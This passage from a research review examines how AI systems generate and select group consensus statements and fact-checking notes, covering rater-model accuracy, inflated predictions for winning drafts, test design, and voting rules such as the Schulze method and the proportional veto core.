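The two rules perform equally well at a correlation of about 0.24. Above that, A's accurate predictions are a better guide to what B would like than B's own noisy ones. Below it, the minimum rule serves B better despite the noise. This could explain why the minimum rule served the least satisfied members worse than the average did in the 2022 study, if most members of a group liked roughly the same drafts. On a question that splits people into camps, the minimum rule could serve the least satisfied members better.

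### What nobody has measured for group statements

The theorems apply wherever their assumptions hold, but the measured declines come from maths problems and from models used in place of people. Nobody has published a curve of real approval against pool size for group statements or fact-checking notes. The similar win rates for pools of 16 and 100 could reflect either shrinking returns or a peak between those sizes.

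Researchers could fill this gap by generating one large pool of drafts per question, drawing random subsets of 1, 4, 16 and 100, and having people rate the draft with the highest predicted score in each subset. If approval fell as the subsets grew from 16 to 100 drafts while the predicted score kept rising, that would be overoptimization.

The size of the shared error is also unknown, but it would be easier to measure. If 50 people rated the same draft, their individual errors would largely cancel out, and most of the remaining gap between predicted and actual average approval would be shared error. Repeating this for winning drafts and random ones would show whether the search selects for that error. The main Supernotes experiment collected roughly five ratings per post, which is too few to measure the shared error of individual drafts.

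## Tests of the predictions against people the model has not seen

Researchers can test whether a rater model predicts one person's rating of one text, whether its combined predictions identify the text that a population likes best, and whether the text that wins a search does as well with real people as predicted. A system that searches over drafts depends on the winner doing well, but most published figures are for predictions of single ratings.

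Good results at one level may not carry over to the next. A rater model that has learned only that some people are generous and others strict will predict individual ratings better than chance, but it gives every draft the same score, so it is useless for choosing between them. Another model might rank volunteers' notes almost perfectly and still overrate a phrase that only language models use. That error would probably go unnoticed until a search through machine-written drafts kept selecting ones that contain the phrase.

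The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models with human feedback, calls the general problem "objective mismatch". Engineers train a reward model to classify preferences accurately, but they want good output from the system that uses it. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, raise the same concern about systems that adapt to individuals. Most research on these systems has tried to improve accuracy, assuming that better ranking leads to better behavior.

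### Predicting one person's rating

De and colleagues built the Supernotes rater model from 2.1 million Community Notes ratings of English-language notes, all from 2023 or later. They sorted the ratings by date and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10%, about 210,000 ratings, for the test. If a note had ratings in more than one period, they removed it from the later ones. Otherwise the model could have learned in training that a particular note was popular and scored well on the test by repeating that.

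This split puts different notes in training and test, but the same contributor could have rated notes in both. The model can't make predictions for someone with no past ratings, because it needs the two numbers that the Community Notes formula infers from those ratings. De and colleagues calculated those numbers from all ratings up to the end of the relevant period. Taken literally, this means that a rater's numbers in the test partly reflect the ratings the model had to predict, which would make the task slightly easier.

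On the test ratings, the model achieved an AUC of 0.85. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and it has a simple interpretation. Take one rating at random that was "helpful" and another that wasn't. The AUC is the probability that the model had given the first a higher chance of being helpful. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. (With three possible ratings, the published figure has to combine several such comparisons.)

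A model can get a fairly high AUC without reading the notes. If half of the raters call 80% of notes helpful and the other half call 40% helpful, a model that uses only which half each rater is in gets an AUC of 0.71. The Supernotes model's AUC of 0.85 is clearly better, but it doesn't measure how well the model can tell two notes apart for the same rater on the same post, which a search requires.

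The Supernotes jury may be especially inaccurate on notes that say the same thing in different words. It receives each text as an embedding, 512 numbers that summarize the text's meaning. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, tried to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Its best models were right about 66% of the time, but models based on embeddings were right only about 59% of the time. Prolific attributes this to embeddings capturing what an answer discusses rather than how well it does so. If the same is true of fact-checking notes, the Supernotes jury should be better at choosing which facts to include than how to word them.

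Prolific also found that accuracy stayed the same when it tested the models on raters who had not been in the training data. The models had difficulty with pairs of answers that looked alike on everything they could measure. This is a company's own study of a different task, but it suggests that new people may be less of a problem for these models than similar texts, which are mostly what a search compares.

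### Why random draws beat the likeliest rating

De and colleagues also checked whether the model's probabilities were well calibrated. When a calibrated model gives ratings a 70% chance of being "helpful", about 70% of them turn out to be "helpful". The researchers found no systematic over- or underconfidence.

The simulated jury draws each juror's rating at random from the predicted probabilities, so those probabilities need to be calibrated. Using each juror's most likely rating instead would inflate the scores and hide differences between drafts. If every juror had a 60% chance of rating draft A helpful and a 90% chance of rating draft B helpful, that method would count every juror as rating both drafts helpful and score them equally, while random draws would usually give B the higher score.

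On real notes, random draws reduced the average gap between predicted and actual helpfulness scores from 0.16 to 0.09. The remaining gap is slightly larger than the 0.08 by which Supernotes beat the best existing notes in the main experiment.

### Picking the best of several notes

Errors in individual predictions can cancel out or add up across a jury. To see which happens, De and colleagues predicted scores for 2,000 notes from the test period. For each post, they checked whether the note with the highest predicted score also had the highest Community Notes score, calculated from all its real ratings.

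| Notes on the post | Jury picked the right top note | Picking at random |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 76% | 50% |
| Three | 73% | 33% |
| More than three | 49% | 25% or less |
| All posts | 70% | 36% |

Even after the drop to 49%, the jury did about twice as well as chance, because guessing also gets harder as the number of notes grows. A search over 100 drafts may miss the very best one, but that matters little if the chosen draft is nearly as good. It would be more useful to measure how far the chosen draft's real score falls below the best one's. Some of the misses also came from noise in the real scores and from a difference in who rates the notes, since contributors on X choose which notes to rate, whereas the jury is a random sample of contributors.

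The result for pairs of notes allows a rough check on the theory of inflated winners. The earlier table of predicted and true approval is based on the assumption that the rater model's errors vary as much as true approval does. A model with errors that large would pick the better of two texts 75% of the time, close to the jury's 76%, so the assumption seems reasonable for notes written by volunteers.

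A hundred drafts by the same language model probably differ less from one another than volunteers' notes do, especially since some volunteers write notes to defend the post. If the standard deviation of the true differences were half as large and the errors stayed the same size, the prediction model would pick the better of two drafts only 65% of the time, and only a fifth of the winner's predicted advantage would be real, instead of half.

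### Predicting a stranger from a paragraph

The DeepMind systems have to predict people who have no rating history, using only what each person has just written.

Tessler and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the Habermas Machine's rater model in their main article and refer readers to its supplement. The rater model outperformed a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues attribute this mainly to the rater model's training on people's actual preferences in this task. A platform that asks a general chat model to answer as voters would may therefore get worse predictions than it would from a small model trained on real votes. But the comparison covered only one chat model, from 2024, and a newer one might do better.

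Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, tested a method that needs no training on ratings. Each of 42 people had written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements on the topic from 1 to 5. The researchers gave each person's opinion to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and presented each statement in the prompt as a paraphrase of that opinion. They then measured the average likelihood the model assigned to the statement's words, and compared each person's five likelihoods with their five ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

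The correlation was positive, but Blair and Larson call it "still somewhat low" even when the model had the full opinion. It was lower when they gave the model only the last quarter, half or three quarters of what the person had written, so more text from each person would probably help. But likelihood as a paraphrase also differs from approval. Someone might happily accept a compromise that they would never have written, and this method would give it a low score.

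Blair and Larson then used such likelihoods to compare ways of writing consensus statements on three questions from the Habermas Machine data. They scored each statement by its highest perplexity for any group member. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. A search that builds the statement word by word scored 2.87, picking the best of four complete drafts scored 6.35, and the original Habermas Machine scored 15.69. No people rated the results. Blair and Larson point out that the Habermas Machine may have done badly because a different model, Chinchilla, wrote its statements. Llama wrote the statements for the other two methods and scored all of them, so part of the gap may reflect how closely a text resembles Llama's own prose. The new search is good at finding statements with high predicted approval, but the weak correlation gives little reason to expect real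 approval to rise as much.

Asking people for more information takes time and doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), nine people each spent about 18 minutes discussing moral dilemmas with a system in a structured dialogue. A language model used each dialogue to predict how that person would label 50 cases. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 53% for a simpler baseline. Because there were only nine participants, the true improvement could be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points.

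Another option is to ask newcomers for a few ratings instead of a longer text. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a model that learns a set of general features of texts and treats each person's taste as a weighted sum of them:

$$\text{score}(\text{person}, \text{text}) = w_1 \phi_1(\text{text}) + w_2 \phi_2(\text{text}) + \dots + w_k \phi_k(\text{text})$$

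The features φ are the same for everyone, so the system only has to estimate the weights *w* for a new person. This approach either clearly beat the alternatives or matched them with a simpler design, depending on how much people in the training data disagreed. Before the search for a group statement began, members could spend a minute or two rating a few varied drafts.

People's inconsistency limits how accurate any of these models can be. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues dropped participants whose ratings were inconsistent. Many of them were probably not paying attention, since the consistency scores in early batches formed two clusters. But the published results describe only the people who remained, and a public consultation can't exclude people for answering inconsistently.

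### How the winning notes scored

The main Supernotes experiment gives some evidence that winning statements score lower with participants than predicted. Every Supernote in it needed a predicted score above 0.40 to be included, but the scores from participants' ratings averaged 0.32 (compared with 0.24 for the best existing notes). De and colleagues report the 0.40 threshold and the 0.32 average but don't compare them. The predictions exceeded the participants' scores by more than 0.08 on average.

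Selection would produce a gap like this. Suppose the drafts for a typical post averaged 0.24 and the winner had a predicted score of 0.40. If half of the winner's predicted advantage was luck, its real score would be 0.32. The entry bar was a second round of selection, because it kept only the posts whose winners had high predicted scores. Ordinary prediction errors could explain the gap only if they leaned in one direction, because errors in both directions would mostly cancel out over 100 notes.

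But the gap could also appear if the predictions were not inflated at all. The Community Notes formula pulls scores towards zero, and the pull is strongest on notes with few ratings. Each Supernote had only about five. If the penalty has the same effect as adding 1.25 ratings that give the note no credit, a note that deserves 0.40 gets

$$0.40 \times \frac{5}{5 + 1.25} = 0.32$$

The simulated jury's scores may not have been pulled in this way, because De and colleagues describe calculating them with a least-squares fit and mention no penalty there. The 95% interval around the Supernotes' average, 0.31 to 0.33, also suggests that the formula compressed the scores from participants' ratings considerably. The participants disagreed so much that, with five ratings each, the notes' scores should have scattered by roughly 0.1 or more by chance. If the interval describes variation across the 100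 notes, they scattered by only about 0.05.

The raters also differed. The simulated jurors came from the whole pool of Community Notes contributors, whereas the participants were 42 paid Americans. De and colleagues placed each participant on the viewpoint line using only about 22 ratings. Participants could also see images that the model couldn't. The rater model had trained on notes written by volunteers, so it may overrate machine-written notes, including those that don't win.

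The 0.24 for existing notes doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations. It seems to come from ratings on X, because De and colleagues say they kept the existing notes' values fixed while placing the participants on the viewpoint line. If so, the 0.32 and the 0.24 also come from different raters and different numbers of ratings.

A reanalysis could narrow this down with little work. The researchers could use the rater model to predict how the same 42 people would rate the same notes, keeping the same five or so raters per note, and then put those predictions through the same formula with the same penalty. If the predicted scores fell to about 0.32, the formula and the choice of raters would explain the gap. If the scores stayed well above that, the model must have overrated the Supernotes.

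Inflated predictions for winning drafts would matter most if nobody rated a note before it appeared. De and colleagues suggest that a system could post a Supernote as soon as its best draft passes a helpfulness threshold. If the predictions for winners are too high, a system with a threshold of 0.40 would post many notes that human raters would have kept off X. The operators could raise the threshold, but they would first need to know how large the inflation is.

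### A sound test

A sound test would start with complete pools, for example 100 drafts for each of 50 posts. The researchers would record every prediction before anyone rated the drafts. For each post, they would take the winner plus two random drafts from each fifth of the predicted ranking. Raters from each side of the divide who had not contributed to the training data would then rate these drafts without knowing which one had won.

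The lower-ranked drafts are important because existing data contain few of them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) reports that people using the Habermas Machine rank only the top four statements selected by the system. In the 2022 study, Bakker and colleagues collected training data after the first round by showing participants only drafts that had ranked first out of sixteen under some setting of the aggregation rule. This lets the model learn from its earlier mistakes, but ratings of the winners alone can't show whether they were better than the drafts the search rejected.

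With both kinds of draft, researchers could separate a general bias in the model from the inflation that selection causes:

$$\text{inflation from selection} = (\text{predicted} - \text{actual})_{\text{winners}} - (\text{predicted} - \text{actual})_{\text{random drafts}}$$

They would need to report this for each group. The following numbers are invented. Approval is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two groups are the same size.

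| | Random drafts, predicted | Random drafts, actual | Winners, predicted | Winners, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Group B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

The search was predicted to raise approval by 0.20 in each group, but it raises approval by 0.17 in group A and only 0.03 in group B. The inflation from selection is therefore 0.03 for A and 0.17 for B. The search has mostly found texts that please A and that the model wrongly predicts B will like, which is the failure a search for cross-group approval is meant to prevent. Averaged over all raters, approval rises by 0.10, half the predicted gain, which hides this failure and makes the system look useful but overconfident.

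Such a test is feasible for fact-checking notes. With 20 raters from each group per draft, it would need 22,000 ratings, about 22 times as many as the main Supernotes experiment collected. If ratings varied as much as they did in that experiment, one group's average rating of a draft would have a margin of error of about 0.17, too wide to rank similar drafts. The average over all 50 winners would be accurate to about 0.02 or 0.03, enough to detect an inflation of 0.08.

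For group statements, the raters have to be the four or five people whose opinions went into the drafts, because only they can say whether they feel represented. The researchers would therefore need many groups, with each member rating about a dozen drafts. They could compare the prediction errors for members who started in the majority and members who started in the minority.

Accuracy should also be checked for groups other than political sides. Tessler and colleagues argue that a rater model should be equally accurate for everyone, and they warn that its predictions may be wrong for people who struggle to express their views or who don't write in standard English. The Habermas Machine's training data underrepresented people over 65. The machine performed about equally well in the representative sample, but Tessler and colleagues say that targeted tests of subgroups are needed to confirm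 this.

They also suggest showing participants the predictions made about them, so they can correct mistakes during the session. Each correction would be a small test of the model against a new person. But people who have trouble expressing themselves may be the least likely to make corrections, so the organizers would still need to ask a random sample of participants to check the predictions about them.

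## Theory and simulations: which drafts to search over and which voting rule to use

A search can only return a draft that the writer model has produced. If the model writes a particular compromise on the sugary drinks tax once in every fifty drafts, 72% of pools of 16 drafts and 13% of pools of 100 won't contain it. If the prompt or the model's training keeps the model from ever writing it, no pool will contain it, and a better rater model or voting rule can't help.

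Whoever shapes the pool therefore has some of a committee chair's agenda-setting power. Blair and Larson point out that organizers lose some of this power when people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. But some of it passes to the language model, because its output determines which trade-offs the group considers, and outsiders can't easily inspect why it includes some trade-offs and not others.

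### Filling the pool

The simplest way to generate drafts is to run the same prompt many times and remove the duplicates. This takes little compute, and the rater model doesn't have to score the same text twice. But the remaining drafts may be many versions of the same few ideas. Removing duplicates also discards how often each idea came up, which some voting rules need.

For Supernotes, De and colleagues gave each prompt a different subset of the volunteers' notes. Three notes have seven non-empty subsets, and five people's paragraphs have 31, so even a small group offers many starting points. Some subsets will leave out an inflammatory note that would spoil any draft containing it. But a group statement based on four of the five paragraphs omits one member's paragraph, and the rater model then has to predict that this member won't like the result.

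A third option is to write drafts from the standpoint of random members of the population. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, describe a random person to a language model and have it write a statement that reflects this person's views but aims for common ground. If a tenth of the population opposes any new tax, about a tenth of the drafts will start from that position. This risks stereotyping, because the model has to predict what, say, a 72-year-old Catholic nurse from Missouri thinks about abortion. A consultation that has collected people's own paragraphs can use those instead.

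Of these methods, only revision after criticism brings in new information from the members. Tessler and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine could run for more rounds, although their experiments stopped after one round of criticism. But every revised draft is based partly on the first winner, so a position that lost early may be hard to bring back.

Chooi and colleagues also tried a version of this last step, in which the model read 100 existing statements before writing a new one. They chose the persona method for their main experiments, partly because it gave a more interesting spread of statements. They compared the methods only with simulated voters.

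### A veto in proportion to size

The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, lets a narrow majority override everyone else. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions did influence the winning statements, but Chooi and colleagues object that this was true only on average. They want a guarantee for every group, and they base it on the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

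The idea is that 30% of the voters, if they agree among themselves, should be able to rule out roughly the 30% of statements they like least. A coalition blocks a statement if its members all prefer the same set of other statements, and if the coalition's share of the voters plus that set's share of the pool comes to more than 100%. The core consists of the statements that no coalition blocks. For five people and 16 drafts, the thresholds are:

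| Members in the coalition | Drafts they must all prefer to the one they block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 |

A lone dissenter can block any of their three least favorite drafts. Two dissenters can block a draft if both prefer the same ten others to it. The organizer doesn't have to decide in advance who belongs to which camp. By contrast, the online consultation platform Polis looks for statements with high approval in every cluster of users, so it protects only the clusters its software has found.

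Whether a draft is in the core depends only on how people rank the drafts against one another. If two of the five people dislike every draft in the pool, the core will still contain at least one draft, which those two dislike. Being in the core is therefore a weaker condition than having cross-group approval.

### Ninety-nine neutral drafts and one insult

The Schulze method's independence of clones stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, but it can also do harm in machine-written pools. Chooi and colleagues describe a case in which a language model writes 99 neutral summaries and one statement that insults a minority. Voters see the neutral summaries as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze method then selects the insult, because the 99 neutral summaries count for no more than one.

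Under the veto core, the minority can block the insult because it prefers 99% of the pool to that draft, so it only needs to have more than 1% of the voters. The majority can't block the neutral summaries, because the only draft it prefers to them makes up 1% of the pool.

But this protection depends on counting the copies. Suppose the organizer removes duplicates first, leaving one neutral summary and one insult, and the voters split 55 to 45. The minority can no longer block the insult, because its 45% of the voters plus the 50% of the pool it prefers to the insult is less than 100%. The majority can block the neutral summary, because 55% plus 50% is more than 100%, so only the insult is left in the core. A system that uses the veto core should therefore record how often each idea came up, even if it scores each text only once.

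Because the veto core counts copies, a slant in what the model writes can also change the result. Suppose 60% of voters prefer statement X, 40% prefer statement Y, and the model produces Y in 65% of its drafts and X in the rest. The minority can block X, because its 40% of voters plus Y's 65% of drafts is more than 100%. The majority can't block Y, because 60% plus 35% is less than 100%. Y wins only because the model wrote it more often. With the Schulze method, X would win whatever the proportions of drafts, but that method can also select a rare draft that only a narrow majority likes.

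Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the mix of drafts broadly acceptable. They suggest using a model fine-tuned for neutrality, or a base model (one not yet trained to be an assistant), because base models seem more politically moderate. Drafts written from the standpoints of randomly chosen members are probably the easiest to defend, because a position that most people hold will usually appear in most of them.

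They also doubt that independence of clones helps much in practice. The criterion covers only drafts that every voter treats alike, and they cite an election in which the Schulze method failed to treat near-clones as clones.

### How many drafts the guarantee needs

A draft that survives every veto within a pool might still lose to drafts that the model would have written next. Chooi and colleagues measure this with a number they call the critical epsilon:

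$$\varepsilon(a) = \max\left(0,\ \max_{T}\left[\frac{|T|}{n} + \mu(S_T) - 1\right]\right)$$

$T$ is a coalition of some of the $n$ voters, and $\mu(S_T)$ is the probability that everyone in $T$ prefers the writer's next draft to draft $a$. If 30% of voters all prefer the same 80% of possible drafts to $a$, the critical epsilon is at least 0.10, which means the coalition is ten percentage points larger than it needs to be. The best possible value is zero. A hundred voters can form about $10^{30}$ coalitions, but a standard network-flow calculation finds the strongest one without checking them all.

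Drafts with a critical epsilon of at most ε always make up at least a share ε of what the writer produces, so good drafts are easy to generate. For ε = 0.1, a pool of 30 drafts has a 95% chance of containing one. Identifying a good draft is harder. In the worst case, it takes on the order of 1/ε² drafts and as many questions to voters.

The proof uses two statements and a population split exactly in half. Each half can block the other's favorite if its own favorite makes up slightly more than half of the drafts. The correct winner therefore depends on whether the model writes the first statement, say, 51% or 49% of the time. Telling these apart takes thousands of drafts, just as detecting a slight bias in a coin takes thousands of tosses.

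The algorithm itself is short:

1. Draw a pool of drafts.
2. Pick a voter at random and ask which of the remaining drafts they like least.
3. Remove that draft.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, picking a voter at random each time, until one draft is left.

A voter who can't easily pick the worst of many drafts can compare two at a time and carry the less-liked one forward to the next comparison. Narrowing 16 drafts to one takes 15 vetoes, which would require 120 comparisons if every veto were chosen this way. In a group of five, each member could veto three drafts.

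For ε = 0.1 and 95% certainty, the required pool is about 10,800 drafts, according to the formula in the proof. This number doesn't depend on the size of the population.

The theorem assumes that voters' answers are correct. If a rater model answers for them, the guarantee covers only the predicted voters. Vetoes also depend on predicting which drafts people like least, and a rater model trained mostly on ratings of winning drafts, as in 2022, may be least reliable about those.

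The core can also leave many drafts to choose from, because it only rules drafts out. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the remaining draft with the highest Borda score, which is the total of the points a draft gets for its place in each voter's ranking. This rewards drafts somewhat for being liked, which vetoes alone don't do.

### Simulated voters

To test the rules, Chooi and colleagues simulated 100 American adults at a time on six topics. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, wrote one statement from each person's standpoint and ranked all 100 statements as each person might. The researchers gave each voting rule only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. They then calculated the critical epsilon of the statement it selected for all 100.

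The table gives the results for abortion, where the rules differed most. Plurality counts only first choices, and instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first choices. The veto rule is closely related to the algorithm above.

| Rule | Average critical epsilon | 99th percentile | Runs below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.001 | 0.02 | 95% |
| Borda count | 0.008 | 0.14 | 88% |
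| Schulze method | 0.011 | 0.14 | 75% |
| Instant runoff | 0.020 | 0.23 | 65% |
| Random draft | 0.061 | 0.31 | 58% |
| Plurality | 0.087 | 0.33 | 45% |

The Schulze method usually did well, but in its worst runs it picked a draft that some coalition could have blocked with 14 percentage points to spare. Plurality did worse than picking a draft at random on all six topics, presumably because a few first-choice votes are enough to win when 20 voters choose among 20 drafts.

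The veto rule had an advantage because it is designed to achieve exactly what the critical epsilon measures. The more informative results are that 20 voters and 20 drafts were enough, and that the simple Borda count came second on every topic. The rules also finished in the same order on real rankings, including those from participants in the Habermas Machine experiments. The gaps might be larger in a more partisan pool, because here even the random drafts came from a prompt that asked for common ground.

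When gpt-5-mini scored 100 statements at once in the simulation, with its reasoning effort set to low or medium, it ranked them in almost exactly the reverse of the order in which they appeared (correlations of −0.99 and −0.95). This problem could affect any platform that asks a chat model to vote on people's behalf. The researchers got usable rankings by repeatedly asking for the ten best and ten worst of the remaining statements.

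A platform could also skip the election and ask a chat model to write a compromise. Chooi and colleagues tried this with different amounts of information and with three kinds of population. These are the average critical epsilons for abortion:

| Statement | Mixed voters | Progressive voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the veto rule | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Written from the topic alone | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.278 |
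| Written after seeing 20 drafts | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.231 |
| Written after seeing the drafts and 20 voters' rankings | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.198 |
| Written with descriptions of 20 voters | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.107 |
| Picked at random | 0.070 | 0.221 | 0.136 |

The prompted statements were far better than random ones for mixed and progressive voters, but for conservative voters only the model that had descriptions of the voters did better than a random pick. The researchers had expected prompting to work poorly for any lopsided population, because developers train chat models to suit the general public. Since it worked much better for progressives than for conservatives, the model's default compromise on abortion is probably closer to progressive views.

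The pattern was weaker on other topics. On healthcare, the statement written from the topic alone suited conservatives much better than a random one did. The same model simulated the conservative voters, so the results partly depend on how well it imitates conservatives.

The veto rule chose from drafts written from the standpoint of conservative voters. Showing 20 of those drafts to a chat model improved the model's own statement only a little, so the drafts alone don't seem to explain the rule's success. A good pool evidently helps more if a voting rule chooses from it than if a chat model summarizes it.

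Chat models also seem poor at counting votes. With mixed voters, one picked an excellent abortion statement when given only the full list of 100 (average critical epsilon 0.001). When it also received 20 voters' rankings, the average rose to 0.059, about the same as for a random draft.

### Searching inside the text

In all these methods, the writer finishes a draft before anyone judges it. Blair and Larson instead score the text while the model is still writing. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each point there are several likely continuations. The method chooses between them using a simulated version of each member, which is a language model prompted with that member's opinion.

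A token's reward for a member is the logarithm of the probability that the simulated member would write it next. Suppose a statement begins "We support the tax", and the writer proposes "because" or "if" as the next word. The simulated supporter gives "because" a probability of 0.5 and "if" 0.3, while the simulated opponent gives "because" 0.02 and "if" 0.2. The search adds up each member's rewards so far and aims to keep the lowest total as high as possible. If the two totals were equal before this point, it chooses "if".

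Always taking the best next token can lead to hedging, because filler is the safest choice when every meaningful word would put somebody off. Blair and Larson search further ahead in two ways. Their lookahead search considers two options for each of the next four tokens, picks the continuation, out of 16, that is best for the worst-off member, keeps only its first token, and starts again. Their beam search extends each of four partial texts by one token in several ways, keeps the best four results, and repeats until the texts are complete.

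In their main test, beam search reached a perplexity of 2.87, compared with 4.18 for lookahead and 6.35 for the best of four complete drafts. A perplexity of 2.87 means that the text surprised the worst-off simulated member about as much as if each token had been one of three equally likely options. These scores all come from a language model rather than from people.

When asked whether we are living in a golden age of democracy, two of the five members answered yes, but the beam search statement begins by saying that we are not. Beam search still won on this question, averaging 3.2 against 8.6 for best-of-four, whose statement acknowledged both views. A text can evidently be easy for a simulated member to predict and still contradict what the real member wrote.

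In a follow-up test on five questions, Blair and Larson used a different model, Google's Gemma 2, to write the statements. They scored the statements with Gemma 2 and with Llama 3.1, which had not written any of them.

| Method | Gemma's score | Llama's score |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 18.6 | 11.9 |
| Best of 5 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| Best of 50 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Beam search, 4 partial texts | 7.8 | 10.2 |
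| Beam search, 8 partial texts | 12.6 | 12.7 |

Going from 5 drafts to 50 improved Gemma's score by about a quarter but left Llama's almost unchanged. Beam search with four partial texts was nearly as good as best-of-50 by Gemma's scores but clearly worse by Llama's. Overoptimization would produce this pattern, because extra search against one model's scores partly finds texts that only that model scores too favorably. But with 15 runs per method, some of these differences could be chance.

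Keeping eight partial texts instead of four made beam search worse on both scores. Blair and Larson suspect that beam search discards beginnings that score badly at first but would have led to good sentences. The main test compared beam search with only four complete drafts. When it was compared with 50, it did worse on both scores and in rankings by a third model, GPT-4.1.

They also designed a lottery for choosing a statement, with probabilities set so that no coalition could use its proportional share of the probability to get a result that is better for one member and no worse for the others. If 60% of people want only X and 40% want only Y, X has a 60% chance. The lottery is fair before the draw, but afterwards one side gets nothing. The calculation has to consider every possible text, and their test used an artificial language with only 81 of them.

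### Several statements instead of one

A list of statements can give both sides a share without a random draw. Each statement represents one group of people, and the statements may contradict each other. Sara Fish and colleagues proposed this approach in 2023 under the name generative social choice. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extended it to lists with a limited total length.

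The word limit is divided equally among participants. With 80 people and a limit of 160 words, each person gets two, so 20 people who agree can use theirs for a 40-word statement. The algorithm starts with a high approval threshold and prompts a writer model for a statement of a given length that as many people as possible would rate at least that highly. A rater model predicts who would approve. If the approvers have enough words between them, the statement joins the list and the people whose words it uses leave the search. Otherwise, the algorithm tries other lengths and then lowers the threshold. It continues until everyone has a statement.

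With perfect predictions, this guarantees that if a group owns enough words for a statement that all its members would rate at, say, 5 or higher, at least one member will give such a rating to the statement that represents them on the list. The length given to each view also has to match the number of people who hold it. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, two equally long statements would mislead a reader about the balance of views. A proportional list gives the majority view nine tenths of the words.

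The guarantee weakens gradually when the models make mistakes, whereas the theorem about the veto core doesn't allow for prediction errors. If every predicted rating is within one point of the truth, a group's statement can fall short by up to two points. If the writer finds statements with only 80% of the best possible support, a group has to be 25% larger before the guarantee covers it. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm could do much better with equally inaccurate models. But the guarantee requires a limit on the error of every prediction, which nobody can promise for a real rater model.

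The researchers tested the method on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, using GPT-4o as both writer and rater. The Bowling Green list represented 41 people in at most 164 words. On a scale from 1 to 6, people's predicted rating of the statement representing them averaged 3.54. The average was 3.06 when the researchers asked GPT-4o for a proportional list in a single prompt, and 2.79 when they first sorted people into clusters and then had GPT-4o write one statement per cluster. The new method had the highest average on all four datasets, but these ratings also came from GPT-4o, with a different prompt, and no participant saw the lists. Each list took between half an hour and an hour to produce.

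Blair and Larson used the same 41 people's comments to write a single consensus statement. The beam search version includes requests for more affordable housing, better public transport, mental health services, better roads and a welcoming community. Few people would object, but a council couldn't tell from the statement how many residents want each item or what they would give up to get it.

A list is better when people hold incompatible positions and the reader wants to know them. A single text is better when there is room for only one, as under a post on X, or when the group has to act on it together. If the five people discussing sugary drinks disagree mainly about how to spend the tax revenue, a search may find a statement that all of them accept. If two of them reject any such tax, a statement that everyone endorses would probably have to avoid the question, and two short statements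 would be more useful to a minister.

An organizer could search for a single statement first, ask people whether they actually agree with it, and switch to a list if a sizable group does not. The critical epsilon can't replace this check, because it can be zero even if a third of the people reject every draft in the pool.

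## Analyses of the winning texts: whose views they carry and how vague they are

A statement can win everyone's approval by avoiding the disputed question, offering a real compromise, giving readers information they lacked, making the same point in a calmer tone, or using a word that each side understands in its own way. A rater model predicts only how much people will approve, so somebody has to analyse the texts to find out which of these a draft relies on.

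Suppose the five people discussing the tax on sugary drinks receive these two statements:

> A. We support a tax on sugary drinks if the money pays for dentists in schools in the poorest areas.
>
> B. We should protect children's health with measures that are fair to families on low incomes.

They might rate them like this on the seven-point scale:

| Member's main concern | A | B |
|---|---|---|
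| Children's teeth | 7 | 6 |
| The cost to the poor | 6 | 5 |
| Money for the health service | 7 | 5 |
| No new taxes | 3 | 6 |
| Being told what to drink | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Statement A commits the group to a policy and gives several members part of what they wanted. Statement B leaves out the tax and relies on the word "fair", which to one member means spending the revenue on the poor and to another means no tax. The two statements have the same average. A majority vote picks A by 3 to 2, while the minimum rule picks B, the only statement that all five at least somewhat agree with. But a minister who read B couldn't tell whether the group wanted the tax.

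### Whose opinions a statement reflects

To test whether the Habermas Machine favored the majority, Tessler and colleagues converted the members' opinions and the group statement into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They then used a regression to estimate which weighting of the majority's and the minority's opinions comes closest to the statement.

Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of hundreds. If the majority's opinions average (1, 0), the minority's opinion is (0, 1), and the statement is (0.75, 0.30), then the weights are 0.75 and 0.30, and the minority's share is 0.30 / 1.05, or 29%. If the minority is one person in five, a proportional share would be 20%.

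In the initial statements, majority and minority opinions counted roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them. After the round of criticism, minority opinions had more than their proportional weight, probably because members who dislike the first winning statement have the most to criticize.

Extra weight in the text doesn't mean that the statement takes the minority's side, because embeddings tend to capture a text's topic better than its position. A statement that the group considered and rejected a total smoking ban may still have an embedding close to that of an opinion in favor of the ban. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves a new idea that goes beyond the original opinions. A regression on those opinions can't attribute such an idea to anyone.

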